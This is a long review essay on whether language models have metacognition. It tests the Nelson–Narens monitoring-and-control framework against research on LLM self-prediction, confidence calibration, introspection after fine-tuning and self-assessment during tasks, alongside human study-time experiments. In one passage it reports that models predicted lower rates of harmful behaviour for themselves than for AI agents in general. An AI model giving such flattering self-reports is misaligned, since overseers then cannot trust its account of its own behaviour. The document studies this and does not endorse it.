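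Conant and Ashby's theorem supports only the mapping. Nelson and Narens's retrieval loop needs an updated estimate, because the woman's decision to keep searching depends on what the search has produced so far. Only their account of study requires a simulation, because to choose a strategy from her library, the student has to predict how quickly each would work on an item before she has tried any of them on it.

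## Whether trained networks keep an updating model of themselves

Nelson and Narens's requirement of a dynamic model suggests four tests of a trained network. Each must rule out a simpler explanation for accurate self-reports.

| What a self-model should do | Example | Simpler explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Describe this network in particular | Predicting errors that other networks do not make | General knowledge of what language models find hard |
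| Change when the network changes | Expecting to do better on a subject after training on it | A description of the network as it was before |
| Change as a task proceeds | Losing confidence when an attempt goes badly | A rating that drifts the same way whatever happens |
| Predict behaviour in cases not yet met | Predicting its answer to a new question | A memorised record of past behaviour |

### Why good calibration is not enough

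Suppose a test is half easy questions and half hard ones, and a network gets 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones right. A list that assigns 90% confidence to every easy question and 30% to every hard one is perfectly calibrated. Its AUROC is 0.81, higher than the 0.71 Kumaran and colleagues measured for Gemma's verbal confidence.

Yet the list describes only the questions. It would fit any other network with the same success rates. It would stay the same if an attempt went badly or if training improved the network, and it does not predict what the network would answer. Further training would therefore make the list miscalibrated, but a researcher who measured calibration only once would miss this.

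Real confidence ratings are often worse than such a list. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that stated confidence averaged 88% while accuracy was 79%, and that overconfidence was greater on harder questions.

Moran and Whiting (2026) tested whether a model's reported confidence reflects anything specific to that model in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*. They asked 20 models whether they could answer each question in six benchmarks. On factual recall, a single scale of difficulty shared by all the models accounted for most of the variation. The models differed mainly in how hard a question had to be before they answered no.

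Moran and Whiting then compared the models in pairs. If confidence reflects a model's own ability, a model that answers yes should do better on that question than one that answers no. The relation was barely stronger than chance, and it disappeared once they controlled for the models' overall ability. Mathematics looked like an exception, but there the reasoning models tried to solve the problem before answering whether they could. Yes-or-no answers are a coarse measure and could have missed small differences between models. Still, the result resembles the 1986 finding that other people's recall predicted a person's performance better than that person's own judgments did.

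In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models rate their effort and ability, among other things, after 38 kinds of task. The effort and ability ratings often predicted failure better than confidence did. A high effort rating might reflect the network's own processing or only how demanding the task looks, and the researchers take no position on which.

### Predicting its own answers

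Asking a network to predict its answer to a new question tests self-knowledge better than asking it to predict its success rate, because two equally capable networks can answer differently. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about properties of answers they had not yet given. For example, if a model would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", the correct answer to a question about the second character of its completion is "u". The model had to reply without first writing out the completion or any reasoning.

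The main experiment had three steps:

1. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour.
2. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on the same number of examples of that Llama model's behaviour.
3. They tested how well each predicted the Llama model on sets of prompts that neither had trained on.

Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. Since each model predicted itself better than the other model did, a difference in general ability cannot explain both results. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples, so more examples would probably not have closed the gap.

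The advantage has limits. Before the fine-tuning, models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Even afterwards, they could not beat that baseline when predicting the length of a response or the main character of a story they would write. Llama also had no advantage in predicting whether a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would change its answer. It was right 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time.

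*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that, in comparisons of this kind, one model may predict itself better only because the two models differ in their training data or in what they learn easily. A model that is likely to complete the sentence with "Fuji" will tend to guess "u", even if it is only predicting how people usually write.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the network may simulate itself by computing "Fuji" internally and then extracting the second letter. This would fit both the successes and the failures, because the network can do this for one word but not for a whole story, which it has to produce token by token. If so, the network uses its ability to complete sentences, rather than a stored description of itself, as its model of that ability.

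Nelson and Narens could accept this as a mental simulation, but a limited one. It takes nearly as much work as answering, and it shows what the network would say but not how it would reach that answer.

### Two games without self-reports

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested models without fine-tuning them or asking them to describe themselves. In the Second Chance Game, Ackerman gives a model a question it answered in an earlier session, tells it, sometimes falsely, that its answer was wrong, and asks for a different one without showing the earlier answer. To succeed, the model has to work out which answer it would have given and avoid it.

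Models sometimes change their answers just because the prompt is different. To allow for this, Ackerman also ran a version in which the prompt said that the response had been lost and asked the model to choose again. If $c_g$ is the rate of changed answers in the game and $c_n$ is the rate with this neutral prompt, the score is

$$\text{lift} = \frac{c_g - c_n}{1 - c_n}$$

A model that changes 20% of its answers with the neutral prompt and 50% in the game has a lift of 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. Many recent models had a positive lift, but even the best changed their answers only about half as often as they should have.

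Ackerman considered three ways a model could succeed without anticipating its earlier answer. It could choose at random, which would change 75% of its answers when there are four options. But when the original answer had been wrong, nearly all the models chose the right one more often than random guessing would. A model could also pick an implausible option, but most models that changed their answer switched to their original second choice. Or it could make its choice noisier, and several models' probabilities were more evenly spread in the game. Among the models with available token probabilities, only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini improved on both sets of questions in a way that none of these strategies explained.

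These three models seem to anticipate their own answers. The game does not test whether another model could have anticipated them equally well. A network could also succeed by computing its usual answer and suppressing it, so success in the game is better evidence of self-simulation than of a separate self-model.

In the Delegate Game, the model either answers a question or passes it to a teammate whose record it has seen. Ackerman tested whether models delegated the questions they had got wrong in an earlier session. The partial correlation between delegation and earlier errors, controlling for topic, question length and other signs of difficulty, was no more than 0.3 in any of the 17 models. It reached nearly 0.5 when Ackerman replaced correctness with the spread of the model's earlier answer probabilities.

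Signs that a question was difficult often predicted delegation as accurately as the model's own uncertainty did, and models sometimes interpreted these signs incorrectly. Several models delegated more of the questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet made its team more accurate than its better player alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

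### Predicting behaviour across many situations

A person's model of herself covers more than her next answer. She might know that she gives in easily when someone disagrees with her about history but not about mathematics. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested 12 models for this kind of knowledge with nine behavioural evaluations. One evaluation measured how often a model abandoned a right answer under pressure in each of many school and university subjects. The researchers then compared several ways of predicting how this rate varied across subjects.

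| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself from a description | 0.04 |
| The model, asked about itself and shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about capable AI agents in general and shown the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models, each asked about itself and shown the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

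Asking a model about itself was thus no better than asking it about AI agents in general. Each model's answers also fitted other models' behaviour (a correlation of 0.25) almost as well as its own (0.27). Using the word "you" mainly made the answers more flattering, with models predicting a lower rate of harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general.

Similarity between the models does not explain the result, because on one test of whether agents followed a company's policies, about 97% of the reliable variation was specific to each model. On tests of which subjects a model finds hard, the figure was only about 4%, which left little for a self-model to predict. The three frontier models in the study, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, did not predict themselves significantly better than smaller models did, although the data do not rule out a small improvement.

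A faint model-specific signal may remain. Predictions based on the exact questions had a partial correlation of 0.12 with behaviour after Blandfort and Pawar controlled for what other models did. They point out that the correlation could also come from reading the questions well.

These results can be reconciled with those of Binder and colleagues. A network computes a short answer in one pass, so it can report that answer. To report how often it behaves a certain way across hundreds of situations, it would need a summary of its behaviour, because no single pass contains that rate. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that ordinary training never produces such a summary, because it does not reward a network for tracking its own tendencies.

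### After training changes the network

If a network predicts its answers by simulating itself, its predictions should follow any change in its weights. Binder and colleagues tested this with the GPT-4o model they had trained to predict itself. They fine-tuned it further on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about its own behaviour, and this also changed how it answered other prompts. Its self-predictions partly followed the change. On prompts where its answers had changed, they matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%.

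Models can also describe some general tendencies they acquired in training. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples that followed an unstated policy, and that the models could then state the policy. A model trained to write insecure code could say, "The code I write is insecure", although nobody had trained it to describe its code.

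Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, found that a very small change to the weights could produce this ability. Adding a single vector to the activations reproduced nearly all the effect. A simpler explanation is therefore possible, in which one vector pushes a model both towards insecure code and towards the word "insecure" when it describes itself. The description would then be correct and up to date, but no information would have passed from the coding process to the description.

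A model's descriptions of itself can also lag behind its behaviour. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) describes a model with 32 billion weights that learned to make choices according to randomly generated preferences. Early in training it chose well but did not describe the preferences faithfully. By a later checkpoint its choices had improved modestly, to a score of 0.92, while the faithfulness of its descriptions had risen sharply, to 0.83. The model had not been trained to describe itself. Disabling parts of the added weights had an effect five or six layers earlier in the later version than in the early one. Information about the preferences may therefore need to move to suitable layers before the model can report it.

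Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, found a similar problem with knowledge. They asked models "Can you answer this question correctly?" and compared the probability of "yes" with whether the model's answer was right. They then trained seven models on new facts. Every model became more accurate, but six became worse at separating questions they could answer from those they could not. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy, for example, rose from 39% to 51%, while the AUROC of its judgments fell from 0.739 to 0.519, close to chance.

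Such training can damage a network in other ways, so Fu and colleagues also tried a gentler method on the larger Qwen2.5-7B. They corrected only the wrong part of each of the model's own answers and trained the model on the corrected part. Accuracy on new questions stayed at about 68%, but the AUROC still fell from 0.688 to 0.603. They then trained a separate set of weights to judge what the model could answer at successive stages of the update, which raised the AUROC to 0.770.

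The separate weights also went out of date. Over three rounds of new facts, their AUROC fell from 0.798 to 0.754 when the researchers left them unchanged, but stayed near 0.80 when the researchers retrained them each round.

A fall in AUROC could mean that the judgments still describe the old network, or only that training made them noisier. Comparing the judgments with both the old and the new behaviour, as Binder and colleagues did, would distinguish these explanations.

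Training a network to describe itself can also change the behaviour it learns to describe. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models learned to predict that behaviour, but the fine-tuning also changed it, so they partly described how they had behaved before. Another round of training on the new behaviour could change it again.

### Revising an estimate during a task

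The framework also requires a network's model of itself to change within a single task, while the network's weights stay the same. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) compared people with two chatbots, ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, in a game of identifying sketches. After five practice sketches with the correct answers, each player predicted how many of the next 20 they would get right. They received no feedback on those 20, and afterwards estimated how many they had got right.

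| | Correct | Predicted before | Estimated after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |

People's estimates became slightly more accurate after they had done the task, while both chatbots' estimates became much less accurate. Yet ChatGPT's confidence in its individual guesses distinguished right guesses from wrong ones nearly as well as people's did (AUROC 0.76 versus 0.79). That useful information about single guesses did not carry over to its estimate of the total.

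*Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) cites Ackerman's study as evidence that models can show something like metacognition, and the study by Cash and colleagues as evidence that they are still far from making effective confidence judgments. The two studies conflict less than this suggests. Ackerman tested decisions about single questions, and ChatGPT also did fairly well at single judgments in the sketching game used by Cash and colleagues. Its clearest failure in that game was in revising its overall estimate.

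In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, each of which paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The model estimated its chance of success on each contract and then accepted or declined it. Its earlier decisions and results stayed in the prompt as explicit feedback. The researchers chose contracts so that the model could complete half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average.

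Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted most contracts at first but only about half by the fifth, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and earned almost nothing. However, Sonnet did not get better at telling which tasks it could do, and its average estimate of success fell only a little. Every model's average estimate stayed above 50%, although half the tasks were beyond it. Sonnet had mostly become more cautious, which does not require a better model of its own abilities. Koriat and Goldsmith's students similarly raised their threshold for answering when the penalty was larger.

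In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues asked ten models for their chance of success after every action in 500 software tasks. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. The researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models became familiar with each task. Four of the ten models were significantly better at separating successes from failures at the end than at the first step.

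In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), by contrast, agents' confidence fell as they worked, but by about as much in tasks that succeeded as in tasks that failed. An agent that lowered its confidence by a fixed amount at every step would produce the same pattern, so the fall is not evidence that the agents were tracking their own progress.

Fu and colleagues found a change that did depend on the attempt. They had Qwen2.5-7B write solutions to mathematics problems and asked it, at successive points in each solution, whether it could solve the problem. As the solution grew, the judgments moved towards a clear yes on some problems and a clear no on others. The framework describes this kind of updating. However, they measured how well the early judgments predicted the model's final yes-or-no judgment, not whether its answer was right, so the model could have grown more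 certain without its judgments becoming more accurate.

### A model in the weights and a model in the context

A network could keep a model of itself in two places. Training could store it in the weights, where it would stay fixed until further training. Or the network could build it while working, in its activations and in the text of its prompt and output. Fu and colleagues trained judgments of the first kind. An estimate of success that fell during a difficult task would be of the second kind if it depended on how the task was going.

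The framework requires a self-model that changes during a task, because a fixed one can't track the progress of a memory search. Retraining a network's self-judgments after every update keeps them accurate from one version to the next, but within a task they could still be as fixed as a list of easy and hard questions.

Stored knowledge can still contribute to such a model. Nelson and Narens describe a student whose library of strategies need not change during an evening's study, although her estimate of how well she knows each item changes. A network's weights could supply something like the library, including general knowledge of which tasks are hard, but information about the current state of its work has to come from the task.

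Sonnet adjusted to results that the experimenters wrote into its prompt, and any other reader could have learned from the same record. When Blandfort and Pawar gave models a record of their own past behaviour, a separate model used that record to predict their behaviour better than they did themselves, with an average correlation of 0.28 compared with 0.19. In Cox and Raja's terms, a reported failure is ground-level information about what happened in the world. An agent can use it to revise its expectations without monitoring its own reasoning. In the sketching game, where nobody reported the results, the chatbots could judge only from their own work, and their estimates got worse.

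## The direction of information between the levels

When the woman doubts "Sydney", her doubt changes her search, and what she finds changes how much she doubts. Information therefore travels both ways between the levels, yet Nelson and Narens call the relation asymmetric. They put this most strongly in their 1994 restatement, where they write that the meta level modifies the object level "but not vice versa". Their description combines three claims, and each can be false even if the others are true.

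- Direction. Monitoring carries information only towards the meta level, and control only away from it.
- Modelling. The meta level has a model of the object level, and the object level has no model of the meta level.
- Alteration. The meta level changes how the object level works, and the object level does not change how the meta level works.

Direction alone would not rule out the two department chairmen, because each of their messages also travels one way. The other two claims are needed to rule them out.

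### Changing a state and changing a process

Nelson and Narens accept that monitoring changes the state of the meta level's model. This is consistent with their claim that the object level does not alter the meta level, because monitoring doesn't change how the meta level works. Similarly, a warm room changes a thermometer's reading but not its mechanism.

Let $m$ be the state of the meta level's model, $o$ the state of the object level and $a$ the action that the meta level selects. One round of the exchange is then

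$$m' = U(m, o), \qquad a = \pi(m'), \qquad o' = F_a(o)$$

Here $U$ is the rule for updating the model, $\pi$ is the rule for choosing an action, and $F_a$ is how the object level works under that action. Suppose "Sydney" comes to mind slowly and the woman's confidence in it falls from 0.6 to 0.3. The search has changed $m$ but not $U$ or $\pi$. If her threshold is 0.5, she picks a new cue, which changes $F$. The search would contradict the alteration claim only if it changed one of her rules, for example by making her pay less attention to slowness in future.

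The distinction between control and monitoring is not perfectly clear. Nelson and Narens also count as control a message that changes only the object level's state, and monitoring changes the meta level's state in the same way. The claim that control alters the level that receives it, while monitoring does not, therefore separates the two only when the change is to how a process works.

### Reading confidence from effort

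In Nelson and Narens's account of study, monitoring comes first, because a student stops when she judges that she has reached her norm of study. Koriat, Ma'ayan and Nussinson (2006), in *The Intricate Relationships Between Monitoring and Control in Metacognition*, argued that the order is often reversed. They compared this reversal with William James's theory of emotion, in which people who meet a bear are afraid because they run. Similarly, a student may notice that a word pair took a lot of effort and conclude that she will probably forget it.

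The two orders predict opposite effects of study time on confidence. More time should leave students more confident if they use it to raise their mastery of an item, but less confident if they infer their mastery from how much effort the item took.

In the first of seven experiments, 20 students studied 60 Hebrew word pairs for as long as they liked and rated their chance of recalling each one. Their ratings averaged 67.6% for the quicker half of their pairs, which they studied for an average of 4.8 seconds, and 43.9% for the slower half, which they studied for 10.7 seconds. The gamma correlation between time and rating averaged −.42 and was negative for every student. Effort was a useful cue, because about four months later the students recalled 10.9% of the quicker pairs and 3.9% of the slower ones.

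Perhaps hard pairs both take longer and look hard, and effort plays no part in the judgment. When Koriat and colleagues controlled for other people's ratings of difficulty, a correlation of −.24 remained. But those ratings don't capture what a particular student finds hard, so the control is incomplete.

In another experiment, twenty students studied pairs at their own pace over four rounds, and each had a partner who saw every pair for the same time. The gamma correlation between study time and rating averaged −.60 for the students who set the pace and −.36 for their partners, so study time was a better guide to the judgments of the students whose effort it measured.

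Another result counts against the norm of study. Students studied easy pairs for 3.8 seconds and hard pairs for 7.0 seconds. If they had studied every pair to the same norm, their final ratings should have been about equal. Instead they rated the hard pairs much lower, and the gap was about as large as among students who saw every pair for a fixed time. The extra time had not made up for the difficulty, and the students' ratings reflected this.

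### When more effort raises confidence

Koriat and colleagues thought effort could raise confidence as well as lower it. A student may also spend longer on something because it matters to her, and the extra time should then make her more confident. To separate the two cases, they varied the reward, first for word pairs and then for puzzles in which people chose the shape that completed a pattern.

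| Likely reason for spending longer | Time per item | Average judgment |
|---|---|---|
| The word pair needed it | 4.8 s → 10.7 s | 67.6% → 43.9% |
| The word pair was worth three points instead of one | 3.5 s → 4.2 s | 63.0% → 66.9% |
| The puzzle needed it (one-point puzzles) | Quicker half → slower half | 73.1% → 61.4% |
| The puzzle was worth five points instead of one | 34.8 s → 38.7 s | 67.0% → 69.9% |

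Both effects appeared in the same people at the same time. In the first round with rewarded word pairs, an extra second was associated with a rating about 7.5 points lower when the rewards were equal, and about 5.3 points higher when the reward explained the extra time.

Neither kind of effort was a fully reliable guide to performance. The higher reward made students more confident but did not improve their recall, which was 68.7% for three-point pairs and 68.8% for one-point pairs. On one type of puzzle, people were right 24.5% of the time, no better than chance, yet their average confidence was 68.2%. They were still less confident after slower answers, although speed was unrelated to accuracy on these puzzles.

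Time pressure reversed the original pattern. Koriat and colleagues asked 48 students to study sets of six words and led them to believe they had 15 minutes for 40 sets. Among students who received the same reward for every set, the average rating was 26.6% for the half of the sets they studied more quickly and 49.9% for the slower half. They seem to have judged each set quickly and then spent their time on the easier ones, so here monitoring guided control. The reversal depends on the material. In a pilot with word pairs, which take only a few seconds each, students under time pressure still spent more time on the hard ones.

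### Whether a loop can absorb the findings

Most of this fits the framework as a loop between the two levels. Nelson and Narens describe study as a cycle, so the effort a student spends in one round can inform her next judgment. That information travels from the object level to the meta level, so it counts as monitoring even though control came first. Koriat and colleagues describe the same sequence in recall, where a familiar question prompts a search and the search then raises or lowers the feeling of knowing. Koriat, Ackerman and colleagues (2014) therefore call the links between monitoring and control bidirectional.

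The findings also challenge the framework less than the phrase "monitoring follows control" suggests. Koriat and colleagues think that when the reward is equal, the item largely dictates how long a student spends on it. For Nelson and Narens, control has to come from the meta level, so time that the item dictates is object-level work that the meta level observes, not control. Koriat (2015), in *Knowing by Doing*, adds that the judgments rest on felt effort, of which study time is only an indicator.

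Students stopped studying at very different levels of confidence, which does not fit easily with Nelson and Narens's norm of study. Koriat and colleagues suggest that a student may instead stop when she notices that her effort is no longer increasing. People also treated effort differently depending on its cause. To do this, a meta level needs some record of its own decisions as well as information about the object level, and Nelson and Narens do not describe such a record.

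The four-round experiment also bears on the alteration claim. As the students practised, their ratings depended more on their own study time and less on how hard other people thought the pairs were, so $U$, in the notation above, seems to have changed. If studying changed it, the claim fails in people too. But the meta level might have revised its own rule after seeing which cues worked, and the experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities. Koriat and colleagues warn that their causal conclusions rest mainly on correlations.

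### Two levels running at once

The 1994 restatement assumes that the two levels operate simultaneously rather than in turns, though perhaps at different rates. For example, a student may read continuously but check her understanding only every few paragraphs. Koriat and Helstrup, in *Metacognitive aspects of memory*, likewise describe a student who monitors and regulates her work while doing it.

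The restatement also takes up the psychologist Donald Broadbent's point that in a system with levels, one process alters another rather than only giving it input. A series of steps that each only pass a result to the next has a direction but no levels. When the woman recalls "Canberra" and says it, her memory gives input to her speech, but her doubt about "Sydney" alters her search by leading her to try different cues.

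Koriat and colleagues collected their ratings after study had ended, so their data cannot show whether the levels overlapped. They cite better evidence from Vernon and Usher (2003), who tracked the feeling of knowing during a search and found that it rose or fell with the information the search activated, as the dynamic model requires.

### Self-assessments that a model reads back

When a language model writes "I am not sure about this step", that self-assessment becomes part of the input the model uses to generate all later text, including the answer. Only experiments can establish how much it changes the answer.

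*Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested whether suppressing or inserting confidence-related phrases in a model's written reasoning changes its later confidence. It attributes the changes in confidence to the phrases rather than to the length of the reasoning, which had no consistent effect across models. But in one of its checks, responses of similar length had nearly the same average confidence whether or not the researchers had altered the phrases. This supports the conclusion about length but also suggests the phrases had little effect on average.

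A model's earlier certainty may also make it more certain later. Liu and colleagues describe work by Prasad and Nguyen in which models grew more confident during debates, until the two sides' confidence levels could not both be justified. The models read their opponents' arguments as well as their own, so the result does not isolate the effect of their own earlier statements.

There is even less evidence that self-assessments improve later answers. The harness that showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 its earlier self-assessments did not clearly outperform random retries.

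When a network writes "60% sure," its answering process receives one output of the self-assessment. This does not show that the answering process has a model of the meta level, which would let it predict how the self-assessment would respond to an answer it had not yet given. Researchers could test for such a model by changing how the network judges its answers and checking whether it adjusts those answers before any judgment appears.

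### Training for answers, and what happens to the reports

A language model uses the same weights to answer questions and to report its confidence, so training aimed at one can affect the other. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared models that shared an architecture but differed in their later training. At 32 billion parameters, these were an instruction-tuned Qwen model, a version fine-tuned on long reasoning from a stronger model, and a third model that received reinforcement learning after that fine-tuning. The table gives their results on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The last column estimates average confidence by adding calibration error to accuracy, which assumes that each model was overconfident throughout.

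| Training | Correct | Calibration error | AUROC | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 9.7% | 0.752 | 0.70 | 85% |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning | 65.7% | 0.240 | 0.81 | 90% |
| Reinforcement learning added | 51.3% | 0.183 | 0.93 | 70% |

On this estimate, fine-tuning improved calibration mainly by improving the answers. The model was already about 85% confident when it got a tenth of the problems right, and its accuracy then caught up. Reinforcement learning instead lowered confidence by about 20 points. AUROC rose at both stages, which suggests that confidence also became better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

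Factual questions gave a less favourable result. Across two benchmarks, the instruction-tuned model declined to answer 2,492 times, the fine-tuned model 76 times and the model with reinforcement learning 63 times. Their accuracy hardly differed, at 35% to 36% on one benchmark and 5% to 7% on the other, so training for reasoning had almost eliminated "I don't know" without adding much knowledge. DeepSeek R1 also seldom declined in this study, but it withdrew nearly all its answers when Cacioli asked about them afterwards. A model's caution therefore depends on when and how someone asks for it.

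On the larger benchmark, calibration error for the factual questions that the models attempted rose from 0.623 to 0.702 after fine-tuning, then fell to 0.624 after reinforcement learning. These figures are not strictly comparable because the first model skipped many questions that the other two attempted.

Other kinds of training have smaller effects. In a comparison by Cacioli that Liu and colleagues describe, instruction tuning made the confidence of Llama 3 models slightly less informative relative to their performance (a lower ratio of meta-d′ to d′). The drop was larger for science questions than for subjects such as history and art.

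Training a model's meta-level abilities can also change its object level. Liu and colleagues cite a finding by Chen and colleagues that improving a model's ability to verify its own answers improved its reasoning. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models to predict their own behaviour, the training also changed that behaviour.

### Long reasoning and confidence

Researchers disagree about whether reasoning at length makes a model's confidence more accurate. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that reasoning models were better calibrated than their non-reasoning counterparts in 33 of 36 settings. This held even on knowledge tests where both kinds of model were about equally accurate, so better answers cannot fully explain the better calibration. Calibration also improved gradually during reasoning, which suggests that the models revised their confidence as they reasoned.

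*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) reports the opposite, that giving models a reasoning budget can make them overconfident. It notes that stated confidence may reflect how fluent the preceding reasoning was. Liu and colleagues describe a study by Sha and colleagues in which long reasoning raised accuracy but made it harder for models to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. The study covered only digit-manipulation tasks.

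Some of the conflict may come from who decides the length of the reasoning. Zeng and colleagues found that models expressed more confidence after shorter reasoning, much as Koriat's students did after shorter study. The models set the length themselves, and hard problems probably made it longer. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* set the length through instructions, such as to answer directly or to write two or three sentences first. People's ratings also tend to rise with study time when an experimenter chooses the time.

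The resemblance does not show that models base their confidence on their own effort, because harder problems could produce both longer reasoning and lower confidence without either affecting the other. Koriat and colleagues separated effort from difficulty by changing the reward while keeping the difficulty equal. A similar test for models would vary the length of the reasoning on the same problems and check whether confidence changed with the length, the wording or the quality of the steps.

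### Which asymmetry survives

Only the claim about the direction of information clearly holds for both people and language models. It is partly true by definition, but it is still useful when one sentence serves as both monitoring and control. For example, "This step looks wrong, so I will try another method" gives information about work already done, which is monitoring, and changes what comes next, which is control.

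The modelling claim may or may not hold for language models, because a process that reads a self-assessment need not model whatever produced it. Koriat's findings do not contradict the claim in people, since effort informs the meta level about the object level and not the reverse. The alteration claim fails for language models during training, because training can change answers and reports together. A deployed model's weights stay fixed while it works on an answer, so a self-assessment can control that answer only by changing the state of the process.

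A system can still be metacognitive if these two claims don't hold for it. A student who knows what she tends to doubt, and words her answers to avoid it, has an object level that anticipates her monitoring, but she still monitors and controls her work. The levels can also share machinery, since Koriat and Helstrup point out that the same type of process can serve either level in people. But without the asymmetry, researchers have to identify the meta level by finding out which process receives information about the other and acts on it. They also have to repeat tests of a model's self-assessment after further training, even when that training concerned only the answers.

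## What researchers drop when they call a behaviour metacognitive

Since about 2023, researchers have used "metacognition" for many things that language models do. Liu and colleagues surveyed this work in 2026 and found no clear definition. Many papers use the word for plain reflection, in which a model reviews and revises its output. This use is often only loosely connected to the psychology.

Researchers' definitions keep different parts of the Nelson–Narens framework. Lv and colleagues use "metacognitive reasoning" for a model's assessment of whether it knows something, which covers monitoring but not control. Lu and colleagues define "metacognitive confidence" as a model's internal belief that it knows a claim, whether or not the claim is true. Fleig-Goldstein defines "meta-reflection" as maintaining performance by changing strategy when the task changes, and asks for evidence that performance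 would otherwise have dropped. A system could pass this demanding test of control with very little monitoring.

*Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance* (Ji, Grossmann and Karimi, 2026) gives a similar list, which runs from prompts and confidence scores to tool use and agents' memory. Two papers can therefore both report metacognition in language models without testing any of the same assumptions.

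### Prompts that ask for self-evaluation

Wang and Zhao (2024), in *Metacognitive Prompting Improves Understanding in Large Language Models*, wrote a prompt for language-understanding tasks, such as deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. The model goes through five steps:

1. It interprets the text.
2. It makes a preliminary judgment.
3. It critically evaluates that judgment.
4. It gives a final answer and explains it.
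5. It rates its confidence in the whole analysis.

Wang and Zhao based the steps of their prompt on human introspection, and it produced better answers than other prompting methods. If the model evaluates its preliminary judgment and changes its answer as a result, that looks like monitoring followed by control. Better answers do not establish either one, because the evaluation also adds text about the question, and extra reasoning often helps by itself. A researcher could test this by replacing the evaluation with one written for a different judgment and checking whether the final answer follows it.

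The model rates its confidence after giving its final answer, so the rating cannot affect that answer. Whoever wrote the prompt also decided when the model checks its work, by requiring an evaluation every time. The woman who doubts "Sydney", by contrast, checks that answer because something about it seems wrong.

Other researchers have used "metacognitive" to describe different prompts. Liu and colleagues describe a "metacognitive" system prompt that tells a model it has good metacognition. The prompt made the model's stated uncertainty match its internal uncertainty better. They also describe work by Huang and colleagues in which metacognitive prompting meant asking for confidence scores, and asking for them made models easier to talk out of their beliefs. These results do not conflict, because the two prompts have little in common except the name.

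### Naming the skill a problem needs

In *Metacognitive Capabilities of LLMs*, Didolkar, Goyal and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to name the skill that each of 7,500 competition mathematics problems required. It produced about 5,000 names, many of them too specific to use again. It labelled a problem about a circle inside a triangle, for example, "understanding_of_triangle_properties_and_circle_radius_calculation". The researchers then had GPT-4 group the names into 117 broader skills, and it put this problem under "understanding_of_triangles".

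To test the labels, the researchers had a model choose a skill label for each new problem, then gave it worked examples with the same label. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy with different kinds of examples.

| Examples shown | Correct |
|---|---|
| Standard worked examples | 42.2% |
| Complex worked examples | 50.3% |
| Examples on the same broad topic, such as algebra | 50.3% |
| Examples with the same skill label | 53.9% |

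The labels helped, but choosing examples by topic alone produced most of the same improvement over the standard examples. Didolkar and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 has metacognitive knowledge, because it can name the skills it applies. But GPT-4 could have labelled the problems by recognising their type, as a teacher does. The researchers did not compare the labels with how GPT-4 solved the problems, so there is no evidence that information passed from the solving process to the labels.

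GPT-4's labels also helped Mixtral, a weaker model. The researchers take this as a sign that the knowledge is useful to other models, but the labels would also help Mixtral if they described the problems rather than GPT-4. A better test of self-knowledge would be whether each model gains more from its own labels than from equally good labels by another model. Binder and colleagues similarly compared models' predictions of themselves and each other.

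Researchers' use of the word "metacognitive" has a precedent in psychology. In 1979, before Nelson and Narens published their framework, John Flavell counted knowledge about tasks and strategies as metacognitive knowledge. In the Nelson–Narens framework, such knowledge belongs in a student's library of strategies. It can help her decide how to study, but it doesn't include information about how well her studying is going.

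### Saving reasoning for later

In a later study, *Metacognitive Reuse* (Didolkar, Ballas and colleagues, 2025), a 70-billion-parameter Llama model solved 1,000 mathematics problems. It then criticised each of its solutions and turned the useful steps into short named instructions, which the researchers call behaviours. One of them, "systematic_counting", is an instruction to count possibilities digit by digit so as not to miss any or count any twice. The researchers collected these behaviours in a handbook, including ones drawn from wrong solutions.

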